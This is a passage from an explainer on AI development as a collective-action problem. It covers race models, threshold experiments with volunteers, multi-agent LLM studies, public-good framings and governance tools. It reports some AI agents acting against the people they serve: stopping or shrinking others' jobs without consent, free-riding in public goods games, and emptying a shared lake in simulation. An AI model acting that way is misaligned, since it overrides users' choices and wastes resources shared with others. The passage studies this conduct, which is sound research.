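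Gan reached a similar result with a model in which each new laboratory brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. Each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger it creates, and that share shrinks as others join. Each new laboratory also gives the others one more rival to win customers from. With his illustrative figures, two laboratories each devote 11% of their computing power to making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three laboratories, each devotes 50% and the chance is 75%. With four, each devotes 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%.

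Those figures assume that the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many laboratories there are. If instead each new laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, laboratories do not necessarily work faster as their number grows, and may even slow down. Total danger still rises in Gan's examples because there are more sources of it.

Such a race can make a safety rule less effective. Gan calculates that if all three laboratories had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would raise their spending on capability from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. He expects the same problem with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

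A large field is also more likely to include a reckless developer. *To regulate or not* (2019) found that safe behaviour depends more on regulation as the number of developers grows, because a single unsafe developer can win the race. If each developer had an independent 10% chance of being reckless, the chance of having at least one reckless developer would be 27% in a group of three and 65% in a group of ten.

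Most of these models fix the number of competitors in advance. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) instead lets teams decide whether to enter a contest in which losers also pay for their research. Only the most competitive teams enter, so few teams race seriously. This makes a race among dozens of leading developers unlikely, but a company with no hope of winning could still release something dangerous.

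### What should rivals know about each other?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 0.3, it sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it is ahead by 1 or more, it can take full precautions. Public knowledge is therefore dangerous mainly when the top two teams are close in capability.

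Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two companies can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Danger arises when the leading company's technology advances beyond what anyone knows how to make safe. If each company can see the other's progress, both may match the pace of safety knowledge, because each knows its rival can respond if it speeds up. If new capabilities stay hidden for a time, restraint is harder to sustain, just as slow detection of cheating weakens an agreement in the RAND model.

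The two models disagree because their players can do different things with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only adjust its precautions in response. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can use the same knowledge to reward restraint and punish cheating. The second model is closer to reality as long as developers can still respond to each other's releases. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

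Sharing discoveries has a different effect from revealing how advanced a company is. If every company in Gan's model published its findings on capability immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that was best for them as a group. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use whatever the companies published.

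### Does greater danger make developers more careful?

In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, people cooperate more when they expect failure to be worse. Fudenberg and Koh also find that greater danger favours restraint. Suppose two companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, but only 5% if both kept pace with safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies would be better off showing restraint once racing carried a danger of more than about 5% a year. Each might still race at that level if it expected its rival to. If the danger were high enough, mutual racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

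In Tan's model, the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI, because each expects to suffer the catastrophe no matter who causes it. Dziuda gives the same reason why companies keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off.

The two results are compatible. In the threshold model, the expected benefit of cooperating is the loss from failure multiplied by the chance that one person's choice prevents it. Doubling the loss doubles the benefit if that chance is 18%, but changes nothing if the chance is zero, as it is for a company convinced that its rival will go ahead regardless. Warnings about AI are therefore most likely to change a developer's behaviour if the developer also believes its own restraint would make a catastrophe less likely.

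## What do experiments with people and AI agents show?

Researchers can't rerun the race to AGI to see what makes developers cooperate, so they have tested the models' predictions on volunteers who play for small sums of money. More recently, they have tested AI agents, which are language models that can take actions as well as answer questions, by giving them simulated resources to share.

### Saving up against a disaster

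Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised the best-known experiment on threshold dilemmas in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes how six players each started with €40 and chose in each of ten rounds whether to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version.

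A player who paid a fair share of the target gave €20 and had €20 left. In a group that paid nothing, each player would keep an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Reaching the target was therefore clearly worthwhile only at a 90% risk, and even then only about half of the groups did so.

Communication helps groups cooperate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later version of the game in which three players had to pay the maximum in the first three rounds while three richer players paid nothing. The rich players continued to pay less, but groups did much better when players could announce how much they planned to contribute, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective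 risks* also found that communication improved results, although it did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players, unlike Milinski's, do not know exactly how much they have to save. The 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

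A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. This version was a stag hunt, so a student who expected the other nine to buy 135 chips had good reason to buy the last 15 to prevent a loss of €15.

In another version, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and the students learned it only after buying. This uncertainty turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Once a group had bought its 100 cheap chips, each further chip cost its buyer €1 and lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The lower risk was worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 return, the chip was worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the ten students together.

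| What the students did not know | Average number of chips a group bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The number of chips needed (100 to 200) | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty also made pledges less reliable. When students knew how many chips they needed, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged. When only that number was uncertain, the average group pledged about 158 chips and bought 77.

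A little uncertainty about the threshold is enough to stop groups from avoiding disaster. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, 40% of groups avoided disaster when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, and none did when it lay between 140 and 160. The payoffs imply a change at about this point. An expensive chip is worth €1.55 to its buyer when the range is 10, which is more than it costs, but only €0.80 when the range is 20.

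AI developers face a much wider range. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it could escape its makers' control, or how much safety research would prevent that, so each company can tell itself that its next model is still safe. If the students' behaviour is a guide, finding out where the danger begins would encourage cooperation more than working out exactly how bad a catastrophe would be. Companies could agree on a limit, but crossing an arbitrary line does not in itself cause a disaster, so fear would not keep them from crossing it as it did in the laboratory.

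A large enough potential loss can still support cooperation. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, an expensive chip would have been worth €1.55 to its buyer even with a range of 100, and cooperation would have been an equilibrium again. A developer who believed that an AI catastrophe would be vastly worse than the sacrifice needed to avoid it might therefore cooperate despite the uncertainty.

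Better evidence may also arrive late, after developers have got used to ignoring the danger. Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of late evidence with 240 people in groups of six, using rules much like Milinski's. Players either knew that the threshold was $120 or knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

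| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that raised at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 70% |

The precise warning led groups to contribute significantly more in the second half of the game. But each version had only ten groups, so the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Only 20% of the groups that received the precise warning raised the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although this would have cost each player just $2 more than an equal share of $120. Tests for dangerous capabilities might provide such warnings for AI, but the warnings would have to be far more precise than "somewhere in the next few years".

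### People in an AI race

In the threshold games, nobody gains by reaching the danger first. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a prize for winning. They recruited people online, paired them as rival companies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 points more whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

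A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their points from the race, depending on the version, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version.

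Players nevertheless chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time in the three versions. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful in the 90% version than in the 60% version, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held. One reason may be that a tiny lead was enough to win. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was worth about 99 points on average, even in the 90% version.

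The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. Players had roughly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had chosen it in the round before. This fits Askell and colleagues' account of how neglect of safety spreads from one company to another. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and they caution that it does not prove that one move caused the next.

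The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often in some circumstances, mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Even this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. A setback also hurt only the winner, so the experiment is better evidence about how people race than about whether they would race at everyone else's expense, which is the main worry about AI.

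### From volunteers to companies

Experiments in which students play for a few euros cannot show how often AI companies would cooperate. The differences between versions of a game are more informative than the success rates. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups bought half as many chips when they were uncertain about the threshold. Nothing else had changed, so the uncertainty must have caused the fall. Higher stakes alone would not remove the problem. If every amount in the game were a billion times larger, an expensive chip would still cost its buyer five times what it brought in.

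Real developers can sign contracts, and governments can pass laws or send inspectors. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could only make promises and then choose once, so their failure shows how uncertainty affects cooperation when nobody can enforce an agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg noted that countries in climate negotiations had likewise agreed on a goal of limiting warming to 2°C and then pledged too little to meet it. This parallel gives the experiment's result some support, though countries had many other reasons to pledge little.

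In one respect, cooperation is probably harder for AI developers than for the players in these games. Every player accepted that the disaster was real, because the experimenters had announced it and would take the players' money if it happened. AI developers disagree about whether a threshold exists.

### Fifteen models and a lake

Experiments with AI agents address whether AI systems will themselves ruin what they share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of the same language model fish in one lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The agents can therefore take 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons,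 it never recovers. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture and clean river water.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47%. Most of the others never did, and several emptied the lake in the first month. Each agent in those runs got 20 tons, but could have got 120 over the year if all of them had taken less each month.

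Many of these agents seem not to have understood what they were doing, unlike Hardin's herdsmen, who understand but have no reason to stop. Models that were better at working out how much the group could safely take also kept the resource going for longer. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount extended survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues presented this as a test of a moral principle, "What if everybody does that?", but the reminder also told the agents the sustainable amount, which many of them had been getting wrong.

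When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four cooperating GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. Agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by 22%.

All of these models are now obsolete, and the survival rates are a poor guide to current models, which are much better at this kind of planning. But better reasoning does not guarantee cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported that models trained to reason before they answer became free riders in public goods games.

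### Copying whatever pays

Users may also choose selfish agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told three small models to act either selfishly or for the good of the group, and had them write strategies for a public goods game, a threshold game and a shared resource that could run out. They then simulated 512 users who could see how well another user's agent was doing and copy its model and instructions. In the larger groups, of 64 agents, selfish instructions took over and nearly everyone did poorly.

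This is much closer to Hardin's story than the empty lake in GovSim is, since each user gained by switching while the group lost. The agents could not communicate, punish anyone or identify who had defected, which made cooperation nearly as hard as possible.

AI agents can also waste a resource by behaving too much alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to spread themselves over services that could complete eight of their requests. Groups in which all nine received the same information left capacity unused, and giving each agent a different number to work from reduced the loss. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar result for traffic. After a shared warning, the agents kept avoiding a road that people kept using, and 129 of the 240 human participants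 averaged journeys of under an hour, while no agent did. The agents in both studies were copies of one another, so they responded to the same message in the same way, even though none of them was greedy.

### One agent for everyone or one each?

The most realistic of these experiments gave agents the kind of office work that companies already give them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models from the Claude, GPT and Qwen families in 77 scenarios. In each scenario, several people wanted something from a resource that could not satisfy them all. Either one agent, the coordinator, served everyone, or each person had a separate agent. In some runs, the separate agents could send messages.

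In the first of four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs. In the second, four programmers each wanted a correction included in a software release, but the testing equipment could not handle all the corrections before the deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone else's. In the fourth, groups ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

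These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a share of the best possible outcome.

| Setting | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator met the special request about twice as often as the separate agents did, on average across the models. Without messages, the separate agents got only 7% of the possible value from the computing budget.

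The agents rarely failed by taking too much, and in the computing setting many did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank others' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Yet runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because an agent was setting priorities.

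At the clinic, agents often failed to act on facts they had. When news about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, Opus 5 agents did better without messages (81%) than with them (70%). In the group orders, other agents had almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent's working memory in time in only 47% to 67% of cases.

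Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting. Teams with a lead agent instructed to get the most value from the computing budget did better than leaderless teams at every size, and better than those with the coordinator at sizes four and eight. Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what other callers reported raised Opus 5's success at the clinic from 71% to 95%. For group orders, blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages helped, but adding a lead agent made almost no difference.

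The comparison does not isolate the effect of divided loyalties, because the coordinator could also see everyone's requests from the start. Most of the failures came from poor coordination, which better instructions could fix even though the users still wanted different things. A tragedy of the commons would be harder to fix, because its users take too much even when they know what the others need. The experimenters who made these fixes also controlled the whole system. Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents working for different people may meet in a shared workspace where nobody has appointed a lead.

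## Whose collective good is AI safety?

In these experiments, the researchers decided who belonged to the group and what counted as success. Nobody has that authority over AI development, so anyone who calls AI safety a collective good has to explain what the good is and who shares in it.

Bostrom described lower existential risk as a global public good, which means the whole world benefits from it. In the same passage, which a commenter quoted in the discussion of *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, he denied that national sovereignty was a "legitimate excuse" for ignoring a major risk of this kind. A country that makes human extinction less likely protects every other country too, but has no way to charge them for it. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, extended the argument to companies in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).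 He argued that companies have many ways to profit from a more capable model but few ways to profit from a safeguard that also protects their rivals.

Survival is a simple case because no one can be excluded from it. AI safety also covers harms such as biased decisions and privacy breaches, and protection from these does not always reach everyone.

### Safety and the means of providing it

Blomquist, Siegel and co-authors at Chinese, American and other institutions wrote *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They distinguish safety itself from the means of providing it. Chips, research money and skilled staff are rival and excludable, so companies and countries compete for them. The knowledge researchers produce with them is closer to a public good. If one laboratory finds a better way to see how a model reaches its answers, patents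 and secrecy may delay others from using the method, but it usually spreads eventually.

Blomquist and colleagues find public goods at three levels, each with a limitation. Shared tests and safety protocols are technical public goods, although people have to build and maintain them, unlike clean air. Scientific understanding of AI becomes more useful as more people add to it, but the experts who can apply it work in only a few places. Any country can copy a good procedure for responding to accidents, but the trained staff needed to run it are scarce.

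They list seven possible versions of the good, including people's ability to make their own decisions, and do not choose between them. Some are weak candidates for a collective good. Equipment and training for developing AI is one, because a computing centre can serve only so many users and its owner can turn people away. A poor country may have a strong claim to such help, but on grounds of fairness rather than because the help is a collective good.

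### Reactors and vaccines

International safety rules often began as national ones. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the United States improved its own rules, and those changes later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety rules developed similarly. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that AI rules could follow the same path, and that starting locally would keep it clear who is responsible. But this path depends on accidents that people survive and learn from, so it suits failures in hospitals or power grids better than a sudden global catastrophe.

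A powerful state might also provide safety for selfish reasons. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for a group in which some member gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. For example, a country might build an asteroid defence for itself and protect everyone. The United States or China could likewise enforce strict AI standards for its own benefit. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that states acting alone may also intensify the race.

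They compare shared safety research to medical knowledge, since a treatment works just as well when another country learns of it. They also cite COVID-19 vaccines, which were distributed unequally, as a public good that markets undersupplied. This example is less apt because, although lower infection rates benefit everyone, a dose of vaccine is a private good, and rich countries could buy doses first. Similarly, if a developer makes a dangerous model safe, everyone is safer, but the medical advice and higher incomes that AI might bring go only to people with access to them. Safe AI could therefore still leave most people with few of its benefits.

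### Three tensions

Blomquist and colleagues worry that making safety everyone's responsibility could weaken the pressure on the few companies and states that create most of the danger.

They also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which research that makes AI safer can also make it more powerful. Suppose a published method halves the danger of any model but lets rivals build models that, before that reduction, would be three times as dangerous as their current ones. Each rival's new model would then be one and a half times as dangerous as its old one. The lighthouse comparison fails here because a lighthouse does not help anyone build a more dangerous ship.

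Some safety work, such as accident procedures, tests for discriminatory results and shutdown mechanisms, carries little of this risk. Reliability research is harder to separate from ordinary product improvement, since a more reliable model is also more useful. Companies can exploit this overlap by presenting ordinary improvements as safety work, a practice called "safety-washing". For sensitive discoveries, Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could share the main principles and keep the technical details secret.

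The remaining tension is fairness to developing countries. Many of them feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries, and they may have the same fear about AI safety rules. The UN climate convention addressed this fear with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but rich countries have to do more. A book that Blomquist and colleagues quote estimates that rich countries have used more than three times their share of the atmosphere, while the poorest tenth of the world's people have produced less than 1% of emissions. Most countries have never built a frontier model, so requiring equal contributions to AI safety would be at least as hard to justify as requiring equal contributions to cutting emissions. The prospect of future wealth from AI is not a sufficient answer, because a country with no say in the rules today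 cannot count on receiving a share later.

### Who has adopted the phrase?

Several groups had called some aspect of AI a global public good before Blomquist and colleagues examined the idea. Their appendix compares four statements from 2024 and lists prominent scientists and expert bodies as supporters, but no individual government officials.

| Statement | Who made it | What they treated as a global public good |
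|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, July | Chinese academic and government institutions | Shared knowledge and the ability to govern AI |
| Venice statement, September | Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao | AI safety |
| Manhattan Declaration, September | 21 researchers and policy specialists | Scientific understanding of AI |
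| *Governing AI for Humanity*, September | A United Nations advisory body | Several things, including pooled scientific knowledge |

The scientists in Venice were the most direct, writing that global risks made it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". The evidence for the Manhattan Declaration is weaker, because the passage Blomquist and colleagues quote from it does not contain the phrase "global public good". Some officials have used similar language, including Leigh, who called the survival of the species a global public good in May 2026. These supporters agree on less than the shared phrase suggests, since a government could pay for joint research and still refuse any limit on its own AI industry.

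### From shareholders to all of humanity

Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI differ over who has a claim to them. The narrowest basis for a claim is ownership. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposed spreading ownership more widely. Companies would develop AGI within a framework set by a government, and people around the world could buy shares in them. Foreign governments could invest too, according to the LessWrong post *open global investment comparisons and critique*. Bostrom considers the scheme robust because it relies on familiar property rights. But each investor's share of the profits would depend on how much they could afford to invest, and people with no savings would get nothing unless their government invested for them.

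In *AI as commons*, Kostakis and Tympas (2025) would instead give control of an AI system to the people who use it and contribute to it. They call for open-source models, public funding, democratic control and social ownership. One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori organisation in New Zealand that built a model to help revive the Māori language. With the community's consent, it collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days, trained the model on its own hardware, and wrote a licence to prevent anyone from using the data against the community. The project resembles the managed commons that Hardin overlooked, but such a community has no control over dangerous models that others build.

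The community could also include everyone whose work or data contributed to AI, which would make it much larger. Awan, in a 2023 article for the research institute IIASA, called AI a common good because it depends on data from users worldwide. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents profit-sharing partly as compensation for the "centuries of human effort" behind the training data. On this basis, though, someone who has never been online has a weaker claim than a prolific writer, even if both face the same danger.

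If a government taxed AI profits and spent the money at home, its own citizens would benefit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) accepts that taxation might be better overall, but proposes a commitment that companies could adopt without waiting for a political majority and that could send money abroad. A company that adopts the clause promises to donate a share of its profits, and that share depends on how large the profits are relative to world economic output.

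| Part of a company's profit, as a share of world output | Share it must donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the profit between that and $2.68 trillion, and 20% of the rest. This comes to $24 billion plus $464 billion, or $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. If 10 billion people shared the money equally, each would get about $49.

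O'Keefe and colleagues left open how to divide the money and acknowledged that companies might use accounting tricks to avoid paying. They also wanted signatories to stay competitive with companies that did not sign, which limits how much the clause can demand.

International law offers a way to treat a resource as belonging to everyone. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed this for the deep seabed, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the common heritage of mankind". No state may claim it, and an international authority must manage its minerals for humanity, with particular regard for developing countries. The treaty leaves the authority to decide how to divide the benefits. This approach would be harder to apply to AI models, because companies built and own them, whereas the minerals existed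 before anyone had a claim to them. The argument for treating training data as common heritage is stronger, because it came from millions of people.

Bostrom's "common good principle", from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, also includes everyone. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 28*, it holds that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity and reflect moral ideals that most people share. It doesn't specify how to divide the benefits, so a company could claim to follow it by giving everyone a cheap medicine and keeping almost all of the profit.

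In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) argue that because everyone would bear some of the risk from superintelligence, fairness requires that everyone also get a roughly commensurate share of the benefits, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Under their Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider compensating people for exposure to a danger as well as for harm that has already happened, because people who are killed cannot collect damages. They caution that charging for risks while ignoring an activity's wider benefits could discourage useful experiments.

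Agreeing to share wealth and power can also be in everyone's interest while nobody knows who will win. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. An early agreement would therefore work like insurance. It would be harder to reach once a winner emerged, and a commenter on *Superintelligence 28* doubted that a leader would share with its rivals.

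Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, just 5% of its output would be enough to give everyone $40,000 a year. They argue that the most important thing in such a world would be to make sure the rich gave something rather than nothing.

The community might include digital minds, if some AI systems turn out to be capable of suffering. Equal shares would then be hard to define, because a digital mind might copy itself to collect more than one. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this problem for voting, where one solution would be to split one vote among the original and its copies.

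### People who do not exist yet

Future people cannot buy shares, vote or contribute data. In the lecture, Leigh calls them "unrepresented stakeholders" and explains that whether they count depends on a distinction drawn by the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, total wellbeing is what matters, so the loss from extinction includes all the good lives that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, people who never exist have lost nothing.

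This choice affects how quickly to build superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) took the person-affecting view and compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He found that even a high chance of catastrophe was often worth accepting. Suppose that superintelligence would cure ageing and that building it now carries a 20% risk of extinction. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to 1%, but half the people alive today would die in the meantime. Building now gives a person alive today an 80% chance of being cured, while waiting gives them a 49.5% chance (0.5 × 0.99). For future generations, however, waiting raises the chance that humanity survives from 80% to 99%.

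In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom cautioned that he had set aside the goal of minimising existential risk, and that the best timing overall would also depend on other factors. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom was weighing, and he fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65.

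Economists often give future benefits less weight the further away they are. Leigh points out that a discount rate of 5% a year would make one life today worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years, which few people would accept. But he also cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones in which spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI can be justified even if future generations count for nothing.

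### One country's gain and everyone's risk

A simple case shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a company can build a model that would make a profit of $10 trillion and enrich its home country of 100 million people, but would have a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Suppose also that each person would accept a 0.1% chance of death for $1,000, and twice the risk for twice the money.

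The country's citizens would each gain $100,000 and bear a risk that they value at $1,000, so they would want the model. They would still want it at any risk below 10%. Everyone else would bear the same risk and gain nothing. The risk would cost the whole world $8 trillion, which is less than the $10 trillion profit, so the country could pay every foreigner $1,000 and still keep $2.1 trillion. The profit would be enough to compensate everyone only up to a risk of 0.125%. At a risk of 0.2%, for example, the cost would be $16 trillion.

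The table shows what a villager abroad who owns no shares in the company would get at a 0.1% risk, assuming annual world output of $100 trillion.

| Proposal | Who belongs | How it sets shares | What the villager gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Shareholders | By money invested | Nothing |
| National taxation | Citizens of the company's country | By that country's laws | Nothing |
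| Community-controlled AI | Users and contributors | By the members' decision | Nothing, unless the villager is a member |
| Windfall clause | Humanity | A fixed part of profits, with the division left open | $226, if everyone gets the same |
| Common heritage | Humanity, with particular regard for poor countries | By an international authority | $1,250, if everyone gets the same |
| Common good principle | Humanity | Not specified | Some benefit, of no fixed size |
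| Risk Compensation Principle | Everyone exposed to the risk | In proportion to the risk | $1,000 |

The windfall clause would pay less than a quarter of what the villager would need to accept the risk. Equal shares under a common heritage rule would be enough at a 0.1% risk but not at 0.2%. Payment is also not consent, since a village that refused the money would face the same danger. And no payment can reach future people if a catastrophe prevents them from existing. Counting just one future person for each person alive, at the same $1,000, would raise the cost to $16 trillion and rule out the model even at a 0.1% risk.

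LaCroix and Mohseni remark in a footnote that it is "nontrivial" to determine what a common good is. In this example, the answer is easy when the risk is above 10%, because even the citizens who would get rich would reject the model. Between 0.125% and 10%, the answer depends on whether foreigners count, and below 0.125% it depends on whether anyone pays them. LaCroix and Mohseni's threshold model avoids this difficulty because everyone who can suffer from a group's failure is a member of the group and can help prevent it. In reality, AI companies could cooperate perfectly with one another and leave the public in greater danger, for instance by agreeing to hide accidents that would embarrass them all.

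## Could AI be governed as other shared resources have been?

Even if everyone agreed on whom AI safety should protect, someone would still have to get developers to protect them. Governments and communities have managed shared resources by limiting use, keeping people out, charging for harm, issuing a fixed number of permits, or letting users make and enforce their own rules. Each of these methods now has advocates who want to apply it to AI.

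### Limits and fences

A government can limit use directly, for example by capping the size of herds, but it needs something an inspector can count. For AI, this is usually training compute, the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), regulators can measure it easily, check it from outside and estimate it before training starts. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends against using it as the test of whether a model's risk is acceptable.

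Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed combining limits with exclusion. Governments could require risk assessments and advance approval for frontier models, as well as reports on how data centres use their chips. An international agency would monitor these national systems, and a country without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Access to chips is easier to restrict than access to knowledge, because nobody can recall a published training method. Governments could also require a licence to release AGI, an option that *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) considers.

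Ownership is another form of exclusion. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training in one joint project. Like the single owner of Gordon's fishing ground, such a project would have no rivals within those countries. But an owner who overfishes depletes his own stock, whereas most of the risk from a joint AI project would still fall on people outside it.

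An owner also has to be able to guard the resource. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) described how governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villages had managed with restraint. In some of these countries, the state hired too few foresters and paid them so little that many took bribes. Nationalisation in effect opened the forests to everyone. A law that reserved frontier training for licensed companies could fail in the same way if the government could not find companies training without a licence.

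### Prices and permits

A tax on harm leaves companies free to choose how to reduce it. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* offers the formula *T* = *RM*, in which *T* is the tax, *R* is the revenue from an AI system and *M* is its misalignment, from 0 for a system that does what humanity wants to 1 for one that does the opposite. A company with revenue of $10 billion and a misalignment of 0.2 would owe $2 billion. Halving the misalignment would save it $1 billion, so it would have good reason to spend up to that much on the problem. However, a company would owe no tax on a dangerous model that earned no revenue. Nobody can measure *M* reliably, and a company could also lower its tax by making its system look better aligned than it was.

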